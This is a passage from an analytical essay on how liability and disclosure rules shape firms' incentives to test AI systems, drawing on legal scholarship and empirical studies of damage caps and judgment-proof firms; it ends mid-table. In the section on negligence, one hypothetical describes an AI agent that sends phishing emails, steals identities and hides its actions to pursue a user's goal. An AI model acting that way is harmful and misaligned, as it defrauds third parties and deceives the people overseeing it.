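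Suppose a firm's product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the firm is not liable for harm. It earns $1.5 million if it publishes a good test result and $200,000 if it publishes a bad one. When disclosure is compulsory, customers know that a silent firm has not tested, and it earns $800,000. Testing then brings an average of $850,000, a gain of only $50,000. When disclosure is voluntary, a silent firm might be hiding a bad result, so it earns a little less, $700,000. But a firm that tests can now hide a bad result and earn $700,000 instead of $200,000, which raises the average to $1.1 million and the gain from testing to $400,000. A firm whose test costs $200,000 will therefore test only if disclosure is voluntary.

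Compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have, while voluntary disclosure gives them more reason to acquire it. Polinsky and Shavell find that either can be better for society, including under negligence, because in their model firms take the required care and customers bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Customers know they will be fully compensated, so they don't need to know the risk, and the firm includes the expected damages in its price. This equivalence would not hold for a chatbot whose customers rarely recover their losses.

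Compulsory disclosure would not have this drawback if a regulator could also dictate exactly how much firms investigate, but regulators usually know too little to do this. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US rules that required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. The rules also did not require them to test how long the brake cables lasted.

### Strict liability or negligence for AI

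Legal scholars disagree about which liability rule would give AI companies better reasons to test. Weil favours strict liability, while Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School mostly favours negligence. Both are concerned mainly with developers of the most capable models, but much of their reasoning also applies to companies that deploy those models.

Weil first objects to negligence because claimants may be unable to prove it. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a 2024 summary of Weil's longer article, adds that under current law they cannot simply argue that the company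 should not have released the system.

If the missing precaution is a test, the claimant has to prove that the test would have revealed the fault, that the company would have acted on it, and that the action would have prevented this injury. Suppose the chances are 70%, 80% and 80%, each given the steps before it. Each step is likely, but the chance that the test would have prevented the injury is only about 45%, and a claimant normally has to show that prevention was more likely than not. This uncertainty benefits a company that has never run the test. Strict liability removes the problem, since the claimant needs to prove only that the system caused the harm.

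Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that courts often relax this requirement of proof when it would defeat claimants who probably deserve to win. For example, if a manufacturer gave no warning of a danger, courts may presume that the user would have followed a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeal court went further, reasoning that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court or jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In an older case, a captain decided not to search for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but the court made the shipowner pay full damages.

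A court could treat a missing AI test in the same way. But judges would have to choose to extend these rules, and a company setting its testing budget cannot be sure they will. The rules also help most when the claimant already has strong evidence of carelessness. They would do less for someone like Wagner's cancer patient, who may have no evidence that the product is dangerous.

Weil's second objection, also made in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is that negligence law rewards only established safety practices. Ramakrishnan thinks it covers more. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use, and they could likewise find a developer negligent for releasing an AI model. A developer that told a jury it had no means of controlling its model would risk punitive damages.

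Ramakrishnan also sees an advantage in letting a company defend itself with its testing record, as developers sued over chatbots already do. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, lawyers can tell managers that more testing may protect the company from liability. This difference matters most when a disaster would cost more than the company owns.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause $200 billion of harm. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk, advanced measures cost $50 million and leave 0.5%, and comprehensive measures cost $200 million and leave 0.1%. Under strict liability the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so its total expected costs are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, respectively. It chooses the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones are by far the best for society.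 If the advanced measures were enough to escape a negligence claim, they would cost the developer only $50 million, and it would choose them. Ramakrishnan's figures do not support the same conclusion for the comprehensive measures, because even with complete protection from liability these would cost $200 million, more than the $60 million expected cost of taking the basic measures and risking bankruptcy.

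Neither negligence nor strict liability removes the incentive to avoid learning about dangers. Under negligence, a testing record can show that the company was careful, but it can also help claimants prove what caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger. Under strict liability, the record no longer helps as a defence, but most of its disadvantages remain, because knowledge of a danger can still lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep logs showing who used it for a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Negligence gives the developer some reason to avoid the riskier release, while under strict liability the developer benefits from being hard to trace.

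Strict liability can also create a problem for safety measures that a company adds after testing. American product law imposes it for some malfunctions, and an influential statement of that law defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) points out that developers often write AI safety measures as goals, such as filtering harmful content. Every harmful answer that gets through is then a malfunction, however good the filter, and the developer is liable because it set out to prevent such answers. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" and proposes asking instead whether the system was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning.

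The choice between the two rules depends a good deal on who has the evidence. Strict liability looks better when a chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer in writing, because the customer can prove the cause without the company's files and the company cannot protect itself by staying ignorant. It looks worse when only the company's own investigation could connect the system to the harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone will discourage investigation under either rule. One proposal would make developers pay extra damages if they harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough and wants the law to require developers to investigate, with outsiders checking that they do it properly.

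### Requiring tests as well as imposing liability

In the 1980s, Shavell pointed out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that regulators know too little about risks, while liability is too weak when victims don't sue or injurers can't pay. Combining regulation with liability is therefore generally better than relying on either alone. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reach a similar conclusion about testing.

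In the model, a developer with a monopoly decides how novel to make an AI system. A more novel system benefits users more, but its harm to society is more uncertain. In the first of two periods, the developer can release the system to everyone or try it on a very small group. Either way, the developer learns exactly how harmful the system is and then decides whether to offer it in the second period. The trial's only drawback is that it delays the full release. The trial must measure harm to society, whereas companies usually run such trials to learn whether users like a product.

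Without regulation, the developer tests too little because it feels only its own share of the harm. Let u be the total benefit to N users and σ² the expected harm to each person, measured in the same units. The developer runs a trial first if

σ² > u,

but society, which counts the harm to all N users and the developer, would want one if

σ² > u/(N + 1).

With 99 users, a trial is worthwhile for society once the expected harm to each person exceeds 1% of the total benefit, but the developer doesn't run one until that harm exceeds 100% of the total benefit.

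Mandatory testing does not solve the problem by itself, because a developer that learns of a serious harm may release the system anyway. Letting the regulator decide whether to allow the release prevents this, but the developer still makes the system too novel. Making the developer liable for all the harm produces the best result without any other rule.

Guerreiro and colleagues then limit liability in each period to the developer's revenue. Suppose the system would earn $1 million in the first period, with a 10% chance of doing $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million, so a trial would be better for society. But the developer can lose at most the $1 million it earns, and expects to pay only $100,000, so it releases the system immediately. A compulsory trial prevents this. After the trial, even limited liability leads to the right decision, because if the damages would use up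 all the revenue, the developer gains nothing from a release and withdraws the system.

Combining mandatory testing with liability gives the best result whenever a trial is worth the delay. When the risk is too low to justify a trial, requiring one wastes time, but the result is still close to optimal if the trial is short compared with how long people will use the system.

The assumptions remove most of the difficulties that Wagner and Ramakrishnan describe. In the model, the trial reveals every harm, the developer cannot rig it or hide the result, and courts charge the developer for the harm without requiring victims to prove the cause. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the harm would be arduous and require regulators to invest heavily in expertise and computing. If only 2% of victims recovered their losses, a developer could learn from a perfect trial that its system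 was harmful and still profit from releasing it.

### Releasing a system with a known fault

Chatbots make mistakes even after repairs, so a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly before releasing it will usually have written evidence of remaining errors. The table compares such a company with one that released the same chatbot without testing it.

| Penalty | Tested, found the fault and released anyway | Never tested |
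|---|---|---|
| Actual damages | Under strict liability, the company owes the same loss, but its report helps claimants prove the cause. Under negligence, the report is also evidence of carelessness. Punitive damages are possible under both. | The company owes the loss under strict liability if claimants can prove the cause. Under negligence, they may also have to show that a test would have prevented it. |
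| Statutory damages | The fixed sum is usually the same, but some laws set a higher one for reckless or intentional violations. | The company owes the ordinary sum, unless the court considers the failure to test reckless. |
| Class action | One report can support the claims of the whole class, and any increase for recklessness applies many times over. | The class has to produce its own evidence, but can share the cost. |
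| Regulatory fine | The company avoids a fine for having no test on file. If the rule forbids the harm itself, the authority may fine it more because it knew. | The company pays a fine if the law requires a test. Otherwise it pays only if the authority can prove another violation. |

How much worse a company fares for having tested its chatbot depends on how serious the fault was and why the company released the chatbot. A report showing that the chatbot makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces could help the company, but ignoring a warning about a dangerous answer would hurt it. Juries may not draw this distinction as an economist would, so researchers have studied how mock jurors react to companies' risk analyses.

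If a company can be fined for having no test on file and also faces higher damages for faults it knew about, it has a further reason to choose an easy test, because a test that finds nothing protects it from both. Lawmakers could discourage this by reducing penalties for companies that look hard for faults and repair the serious ones.

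## Statistical studies of damages and safety

In the economic models, larger damages lead to more precaution as long as victims can collect them. This is difficult to test with injury data because a state with dangerous hospitals may also have more lawsuits, so a simple comparison of states could make lawsuits look like a cause of injuries. Changes in the law give researchers a better comparison. Since the mid-1980s, when the cost of liability insurance rose sharply, American states have passed many laws, known as tort reform, that limit what injured people can recover. Researchers have mostly studied caps on noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain, grief and other losses without a market price. A cap lowers the expected penalty, so if penalties improve safety, injuries should rise after a state adopts one.

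Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose that preventable injuries rise from 20 to 23 per 1,000 patients in a state that caps damages, and from 20 to 21 in states that don't. The estimated effect of the cap is

(23 − 20) − (21 − 20) = 2

extra injuries per 1,000 patients. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the states, along with changes that affect all of them, such as a new surgical technique. It does not remove anything else that changed only in the capping state. Researchers also have to allow for chance. They call a result significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and null if it falls short of that. A null result can mean that damages make no difference, or that the data are too noisy to reveal one.

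### Damage caps and hospital injuries

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examines hospital safety after Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005. It measures safety with a US health agency's Patient Safety Indicators, which identify preventable injuries from hospital billing records. These injuries rose in the five states compared with states that had not introduced caps. An earlier draft, which used 26 comparison states, found that a broad range of preventable injuries became 10% to 15% more common, according to the Jotwell review *Big Data and Deterrence* (Engstrom, 2015). The increase was gradual, and deaths did not clearly rise.

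Only five states changed their laws, and billing records miss many injuries. Zabinski and Black conceded in the draft that some other change in health care or regulation might have made those hospitals less safe. But the results were similar across the five states and across types of injury, which makes a coincidence less likely.

The effect is surprisingly large given how rarely careless doctors pay for the harm they do. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six claims with merit brings no payment. Most doctors have insurance, and their premiums usually don't depend on their own records. Under these conditions, the models would predict almost no deterrence. But a lawsuit also takes up a doctor's time, causes stress and harms the doctor's reputation, none of which insurance covers.

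Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, examined many more caps and found much smaller effects. Nearly thirty states have caps, most of them dating from the 1980s. They used national samples of hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and patient surveys from 1987 to 2008 to study hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, hospital stays that good outpatient care would have prevented, injuries to mothers during childbirth, and cancer screening. Caps had a small and statistically insignificant effect on every measure. The 95% confidence interval for hospital deaths from the selected conditions extends only to a 2% reduction in the absence of a cap, which rules out a large effect on those deaths. But the hospital records end when the newest caps were at most two years old, so they could hardly show the gradual decline that Zabinski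 and Black describe.

Most other studies have results closer to Frakes and Jena's. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no association between malpractice risk and the quality of care. Mello and colleagues found no evidence that malpractice risk was linked to avoidable hospital stays or readmissions. Of 12 studies that used other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, 7 found no significant association and 5 found one in some analyses.

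A count of null results can understate the effect of liability if many of the studies had little chance of detecting an effect. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, objects that the review mixed subtle changes in the law with other measures of liability, such as insurance premiums, which may have biased it towards finding no effect. Doctors also tend to misunderstand the law and may not notice when it changes. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) adds that only 18 of the 37 studies tested tort reforms, and eight of those 18 covered only obstetrics. It also notes that researchers studying rare injuries may have to pool patients to detect any effect.

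Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps generally do not harm patients. Some of the findings conflict with this conclusion, including Zabinski and Black's result and a 2012 study in which deaths from medical and surgical complications rose after caps. They also warn that many older studies are vulnerable to a newly understood bias. When states adopt reforms in different years, the usual method partly compares states that have just adopted reforms with states that adopted them earlier, whose results may still be changing. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in lower damages, supported the research.

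Caps on damages may not have reduced the legal pressure on doctors much. In the better-designed studies that Courtemanche and Garuccio counted, caps and general tort reform reduced some measure of malpractice risk in ten cases and had no detectable effect in three. But Donohue and Ho's *The Impact of Damage Caps on Malpractice Claims* found no evidence that caps adopted between 1991 and 2004 changed the number of claims, and its estimates varied greatly with the choice of statistical model. If a cap barely affects how often patients sue, its failure to change the quality of care is weak evidence of what a larger penalty would do.

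### When the law changes the standard

Frakes and Jena think that caps on damages have little effect because courts usually find a doctor negligent only for falling below the customary practice of other doctors. If most doctors skip a useful check, skipping it is not negligent, and higher damages give nobody a reason to start doing it. A cap then matters only to doctors who fear that a court will misjudge the custom.

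Frakes and Jena studied states that changed the standard for judging whether doctors were negligent. Courts had once compared doctors with others in the same locality, but about 14 states switched to a national standard during the period they studied. Where care had been worse than the national average, the new rule required more of doctors, and quality improved substantially. Where care had been better, doctors could now have done less without being negligent, but Frakes and Jena found no evidence that quality fell. Fear of lawsuits may not explain the whole improvement, because doctors may also have learned from the new standard that better treatment was available.

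If the same is true of AI deployers, the definition of reasonable testing could matter more than the size of the damages. Most teams in the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production* had no set of test cases, so a court that followed industry custom would excuse most deployers, however high it set damages for the rest. A court or regulator that demanded realistic test cases would require most deployers to change their practices.

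How the law divides damages between defendants may also affect safety. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of several defendants, even one who was only slightly at fault. Many states have limited this rule. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which obstetric care improved after such a reform, three null results and none in which it got worse. Care probably improved because the reform makes the doctor who made the mistake pay more of the damages. Limiting the rule could have a similar effect when a deployer and a developer share the blame for a faulty chatbot, although the party more at fault may be unable to pay.

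The most extreme reform would be to abolish liability. US military medicine comes close, because doctors who treat active-duty patients on a base are immune from malpractice suits. In Frakes and Gruber's research, which Courtemanche and Garuccio summarise, immunity led to fewer diagnostic procedures and lower spending on hospital care, but had no detectable effect on the health of newborns and their mothers. So liability seems to have led doctors to order tests that brought no measurable benefit, at least in childbirth. The evidence on caps on damages is less clear, and in one study caps increased spending on scans. A scan that a doctor orders to protect against a lawsuit is much like a test report that a deployer commissions for its lawyers.

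### Accidental deaths

Outside medicine, researchers have studied laws that replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault insurance. If liability makes drivers more careful, these laws should have increased deaths. Some researchers found a marked increase in New Zealand and Quebec, but others found no effect in the US. Engstrom calls the evidence from nearly a dozen studies mixed.

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, reached a more striking conclusion about other accidents. They associated the reforms of 1981–2000 with about 24,000 fewer deaths from falls, poisonings, drownings, fires and other causes, leaving out road accidents. Their data cover every state and Washington, D.C., in each of the 20 years. In simplified form, their model is

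ln D = βR + state effect + year effect + other factors,

where D is a state's rate of accidental deaths in a given year and R equals 1 if the state has a particular reform and 0 if it does not. The other factors include income, age and alcohol consumption. A β of −0.036, for example, means about 3.5% fewer deaths.

Rubin and Shepherd give several reasons why weaker liability could save lives. Many defendants, such as doctors and makers of medicines or safety equipment, sell things that reduce risk. If liability raises their prices or drives them out of business, people buy less protection. Lower damages may also make potential victims more careful. Some evidence supports the argument about supply, including a study that found the number of emergency doctors grew by 11.5% after certain reforms. But Rubin and Shepherd could not tell which of these effects, if any, explained the change in deaths.

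The main weakness is that the result depends on how the model treats trends. If accidental deaths were already falling in a state when it passed a reform, the reform would appear to have caused a decline that was going to happen anyway. As one of several checks, Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state's death rate to follow its own straight-line trend. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

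| Reform | Deaths in 1981–2000, main model | Change in death rate, main model | Change after allowing for each state's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on noneconomic damages | 5,242 fewer | −3.5% | −2.2% (borderline) |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | 11,798 fewer | −2.6% | +0.9% (not significant) |
| Limits on product liability | 16,841 fewer | −3.8% | +0.1% (not significant) |
| Limits on interest for the time before judgment | 9,060 fewer | −4.9% | −1.7% (not significant) |
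| Courts subtract what the victim's insurance paid | 14,160 more | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Courts may hear what the victim's insurance paid | 4,468 more | +2.4% (borderline) | −1.2% (not significant) |

The benefit of limiting product liability, the largest in the main model, disappears when each state has its own trend. The clearest remaining result is that deaths increase where courts subtract insurance payments from damages, a reform that can leave the injurer paying nothing. Scaling the death counts by the last column changes the total from 24,000 fewer deaths to nearly 7,000 more, though neither total is very reliable. Separate state trends can also hide a real effect that builds up slowly, so the check does not prove the main model wrong.

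The explanation based on prices has another problem, which Rubin and Shepherd partly acknowledge. Manufacturers set the prices of medicines and many other safety products nationally, so a reform in one state could hardly lower them there alone. The reform might still attract doctors to the state. The argument that liability can increase deaths applies to AI only where the system itself reduces danger. Heavy liability for a tool that catches doctors' mistakes could lead to more deaths if hospitals stopped using it, but having fewer shopping chatbots would not.

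### States without punitive damages

*The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi, 1998) tests whether punitive damages improve safety by comparing four states that do not generally allow them (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with the rest of the country. It compares toxic chemical accidents (about 34,000 from 1988 to 1992), releases of toxic chemicals, accidental deaths and insurance premiums.

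The four states were no more dangerous than the others. They had 10.1 chemical accidents per 100,000 people, compared with about 13.5 in the other states. Their rate of accidental deaths was 31.0 per 100,000, compared with 35.1. In both groups, 36% of industrial sites reported reducing toxic releases. Viscusi then used regressions to account for differences such as income and industry, and again found no sign that punitive damages improved safety. He concluded that courts should stop awarding them against companies in safety and environmental cases.

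This study compares states with one another, whereas the studies of caps follow states before and after a change in the law. It therefore cannot separate the effect of having no punitive damages from the effects of other differences between the four states without them and the rest. One of the four, New Hampshire, also allows punitive damages in a few circumstances. The estimates are imprecise as well. In the fuller regression for accidental deaths, states where companies cannot insure against punitive damages had 1.2 fewer deaths per 100,000 than the four states without punitive damages, with a margin of error of about 5 in either direction and an average rate of 38. The data are consistent with anything from punitive damages cutting deaths by a sixth to raising them by a tenth.

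Luban (1998), in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, claimed to find thirteen critical errors in Viscusi's argument. The most important for the statistics is that it overlooks companies doing business in many states. Luban told Multinational Monitor (1999) that a business in one of the four states would consider the law of "any state that they might be sued in". Luban also thinks that punishing outrageous conduct is worthwhile even if it deters nobody. The magazine drew attention to Viscusi's disclosure, in a footnote, of a grant from Exxon, which was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

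Viscusi replied in *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages* (1998) that he had chosen risks that depend on local decisions, such as chemical spills and medical accidents, and had left out nationally marketed products such as cars. National firms would respond to the average penalty across the states where they operate, so the lack of punitive damages in some states would weaken their incentive without removing it. He pointed out that workplace safety does vary with states' workers' compensation rules, and that water pollution varies with state and local differences in how the federal Environmental Protection Agency enforces its rules. He also accepted that no statistical test can prove that an effect is zero.

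Viscusi's reply is persuasive for a chemical plant, whose managers can spend more or less on safety than managers elsewhere, but less so for a firm with a single national policy. The four states had only about 7% of the US population, so such a firm would face nearly the full threat of punitive damages and be equally careful everywhere. Comparing states would then show no difference even if punitive damages had greatly improved safety. A company that runs one chatbot for the whole country fits Luban's description better than Viscusi's.

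### Product liability and innovation

Most research on product liability and innovation measures new products and patents, not injuries. Viscusi and Michael Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) found that higher liability costs were associated with more innovation among manufacturers, except where those costs were very high. Companies can respond to moderate liability by designing safer products, but they can abandon new products when liability is extreme.

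Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied an extreme case in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, many American patients sued over defective jaw implants and silicone breast implants. Vitek, the maker of the jaw implants, went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. Large suppliers concluded that the small sums they earned from implants were not worth the risk, and several stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Congress limited the liability of such suppliers in 1998.

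Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while suppliers' own patents on polymers did not fall significantly. The decline in patenting therefore appeared among the suppliers' customers. The study cannot show whether patients became safer, because the patents that were never filed might have led to life-saving implants or dangerous ones.

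Galasso and Luo's earlier *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found an effect in the opposite direction. When states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, medical device patents fell, especially in fields with frequent malpractice claims. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has more reason to buy a device that prevents mistakes, so inventors have more reason to develop one.

A similar contrast is possible in AI. Liability for deployers could increase demand for better testing tools and more reliable models. But if a developer faced huge claims over a use that earned it very little, such as medical advice through a small company's app, it might forbid that use. Deployers could then lose access to good models as well as dangerous ones.

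### Why the results disagree

Malpractice studies disagree partly because some measure deaths instead of injuries. Suppose that mistakes cause 5% of the deaths in a hospital, and that a cap makes mistakes 10% more common. Deaths would rise by only 0.5%, which is well within Frakes and Jena's 2% limit and too small for most studies to detect. Zabinski and Black would still find many more injuries. This does not fully reconcile the two studies, because Frakes and Jena also found no effect of caps on injuries to mothers.

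The effect of damages also depends on who pays them. An insured doctor whose premium does not depend on past claims has little financial reason to respond to damages. Companies can respond much more. Viscusi cites evidence that workers' compensation, which requires employers to pay for workplace injuries, reduces deaths at work by about a third. An injured worker knows whom to claim from and doesn't have to prove fault, and a large employer's insurance premium usually rises with its injury record. The employer therefore expects to pay for much of the harm, as in the models of strict liability.

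The legal changes also differ in size. A cap reduces the largest awards but does not change smaller claims or the doctor's legal duty. A cap of several hundred thousand dollars would never affect a customer who lost $500 because of a chatbot. The implant suppliers, by contrast, suddenly faced claims far larger than what they could earn from the business. Studies of caps therefore provide little evidence of what would happen if AI deployers, who now pay for very few of their systems' mistakes, had to pay for most of them.

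No setting in these studies closely matches an AI deployer. A deployer resembles a hospital or a large employer more than a single doctor, because its managers choose the precautions and one improvement can protect thousands of people. The evidence on workers' compensation is therefore encouraging, but only for systems whose victims can claim easily. Small losses that customers do not notice are better compared with the injuries of the 98% of negligently injured patients who never sue. The implant cases are most relevant to the relationship between deployers and developers.

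If one state raises damages for AI errors, researchers who compare states will probably miss the effect, because most companies will test a single version of their system for the whole country. They could learn more by comparing AI products the law covers with similar products it does not, as Galasso and Luo did with implants and other medical devices.

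## Evidence on firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Higher damages change a company's behaviour only if it has the money to pay them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes an accident. An order to pay $100,000 is no worse for that person than an order to pay $30,000, because either one takes everything. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. If the harm is h and a company's assets are y, the company minimises

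x + p(x)·min(y, h)

instead of x + p(x)h. Once damages exceed y, raising them further does nothing for safety.

The limit on what a company can lose affects both whether it takes on a dangerous activity and how carefully it carries it out. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm. The company might build the plant because it can lose no more than $100 million, and then spend too little on running it safely.

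A single chatbot error rarely does enough harm to bankrupt a company, but fixed sums owed to each person can add up quickly. Suppose a small company with assets of $2 million lets its vendor intercept customers' chats, and each customer can claim $5,000. The company loses everything once 400 customers have won, so intercepting another 99,600 customers' chats costs it nothing more. AI companies do go bankrupt. The chatbot service Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

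### Why negligence can do better

The developer in Ramakrishnan's example has $5 billion and might cause $200 billion of harm. Under strict liability, it chooses the cheapest of three safety programmes. The table also gives the total cost to society and what the developer would expect to pay under two negligence standards.

| Programme and its price | Remaining risk | Cost to society | Developer's cost: strict liability | Developer's cost: court requires the advanced programme | Developer's cost: court requires the comprehensive programme |
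|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Moving from the basic programme to the comprehensive one would save society $1.61 billion, but under strict liability it would cost the developer an extra $145 million. A negligence standard can lead this developer to adopt the advanced programme, but not the comprehensive one.

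Negligence therefore helps most when the developer has enough assets to choose the programme that the standard requires. Under strict liability, this developer would need assets of more than $8 billion to choose the advanced programme and more than $37.5 billion to choose the comprehensive one. Under negligence, the thresholds fall to $4 billion and $30 billion.

This advantage depends on the court measuring care against the whole $200 billion of possible harm, and on the developer knowing the standard before it sets its budget. The court must also be able to tell a programme that leaves a 1% risk from one that leaves 0.5%, which may be impossible for a disaster that has never happened. In the example, it would also have to require less care from a poorer developer than from a richer one, which negligence law does not ordinarily do. Ramakrishnan accepts that the incentive depends on how closely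 courts' decisions follow reductions in risk.

When the stakes are very large, even a modest chance of escaping liability can affect a developer's choices. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, it could have a reason to choose the safer release, because a jury might then find that it had been careful and was not liable.

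*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, reaches the opposite result when care costs money rather than effort. If an accident bankrupts a company under strict liability, its remaining money goes to victims, so it loses nothing more by having spent some of that money on safety. If the chance of an accident is p, each dollar of care therefore costs the company only 1 − p dollars in expectation. For a company that expects frequent accidents, this discount can make strict liability the stronger incentive. At a 1% risk, the discount is only a cent per dollar, so it barely changes Ramakrishnan's figures.

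### When parent companies stopped paying

A rich company can limit its potential losses by putting a dangerous business into a subsidiary, because a parent company usually does not have to pay its subsidiary's debts. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) studied what happened when the US Supreme Court strengthened this protection.

Under the federal Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. The cleanups on its priority list cost $43 million on average. Some appeals courts used to make a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as the site's operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

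The ruling changed the law only in some regions, because courts elsewhere already took the narrower view. Akey and Appel used difference-in-differences to compare plants in the two groups of regions that had the same parent company or used the same chemicals. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies. Over the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5–9% at the affected plants relative to the others.

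The plants seem to have polluted more because they made 15–17% fewer changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution. Changes to operating practices, such as better record keeping, did not fall detectably. Higher production does not seem to explain the extra pollution, since neither output nor employment changed measurably. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in poor financial health. The theory predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay.

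This is some of the best evidence that limited assets reduce precaution. A court changed the law for the whole country, so the change was not a local response to rising pollution, and comparing plants with the same parent rules out many other explanations. The effect is modest, but the legal change was also modest, because subsidiaries remained liable, as did parents that ran the plants directly.

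A company could put a risky AI product into a subsidiary for the same reason. If it behaved like these manufacturers, it might keep up its paperwork while spending less on repairs. The company's reputation could still suffer if customers knew it owned the subsidiary.

### Strict liability and small polluters

Large companies can also give dangerous work to independent ones. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. The plant contaminated the surrounding area, and the authorities fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the company was worth $32 by then and never paid the fine.

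Alberini and Austin studied injuries from chemical spills in US states from 1987 to 1995 to see whether strict liability had encouraged such arrangements more widely. During those years, the number of states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up less serious toxic sites rose from 27 to 40. The other states required proof of negligence.

Alberini and Austin found that strict liability was associated with fewer injuries once they accounted for how likely each state was to adopt it. States with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as comparable states, and about 40% more after the researchers allowed for permanent differences between states. But states with many past spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. Alberini and Austin therefore estimated each state's probability of adopting it from past spills, past injuries, and facts such as education and public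 spending, and used that probability in their model instead of the law itself. Among the states that had adopted strict liability, injuries fell by roughly 10% over five years.

The reversal depends on the debatable assumption that past injuries predict later ones only through their influence on the law. They may also predict them directly, because the same dangerous plants are still operating. The study is more convincing as a warning about simple comparisons between states than as a measure of how much strict liability helps.

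Its findings on company size are consistent with what happened at Life Sciences. In states with strict liability, 1% more small plants (those with fewer than 20 employees) was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of larger plants. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) had already found that small firms caused a disproportionate number of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills under strict liability, though the law made no such difference for a group of industrial solvents. Large firms may have moved dangerous work to small ones to avoid paying damages, but the data only count plants and injuries in each state, so they cannot show any firm doing this.

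Deployers could avoid liability in a similar way by hiring vendors with few assets. In the lawsuit over Domino's phone orders, the claimant sued the vendor, not the restaurant. If courts made only vendors pay in such cases, large deployers would have little reason to ask whether a cheap vendor could afford to compensate their customers.

### The Texas insurance requirement

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas drillers to buy private coverage for environmental damage they could not pay for. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based each driller's premium on its ability to pay and its safety record. A driller with little money and a bad record therefore had to pay a high premium to stay in business.

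In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the law to measure how far bankruptcy had protected drillers from the cost of their pollution. Companies had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, beginning in March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so drillers could not choose a later deadline. The table, from the paper's online appendix, shows the share of companies leaving the industry.

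| Size of company | Left in the year before the requirement | Left in the year it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
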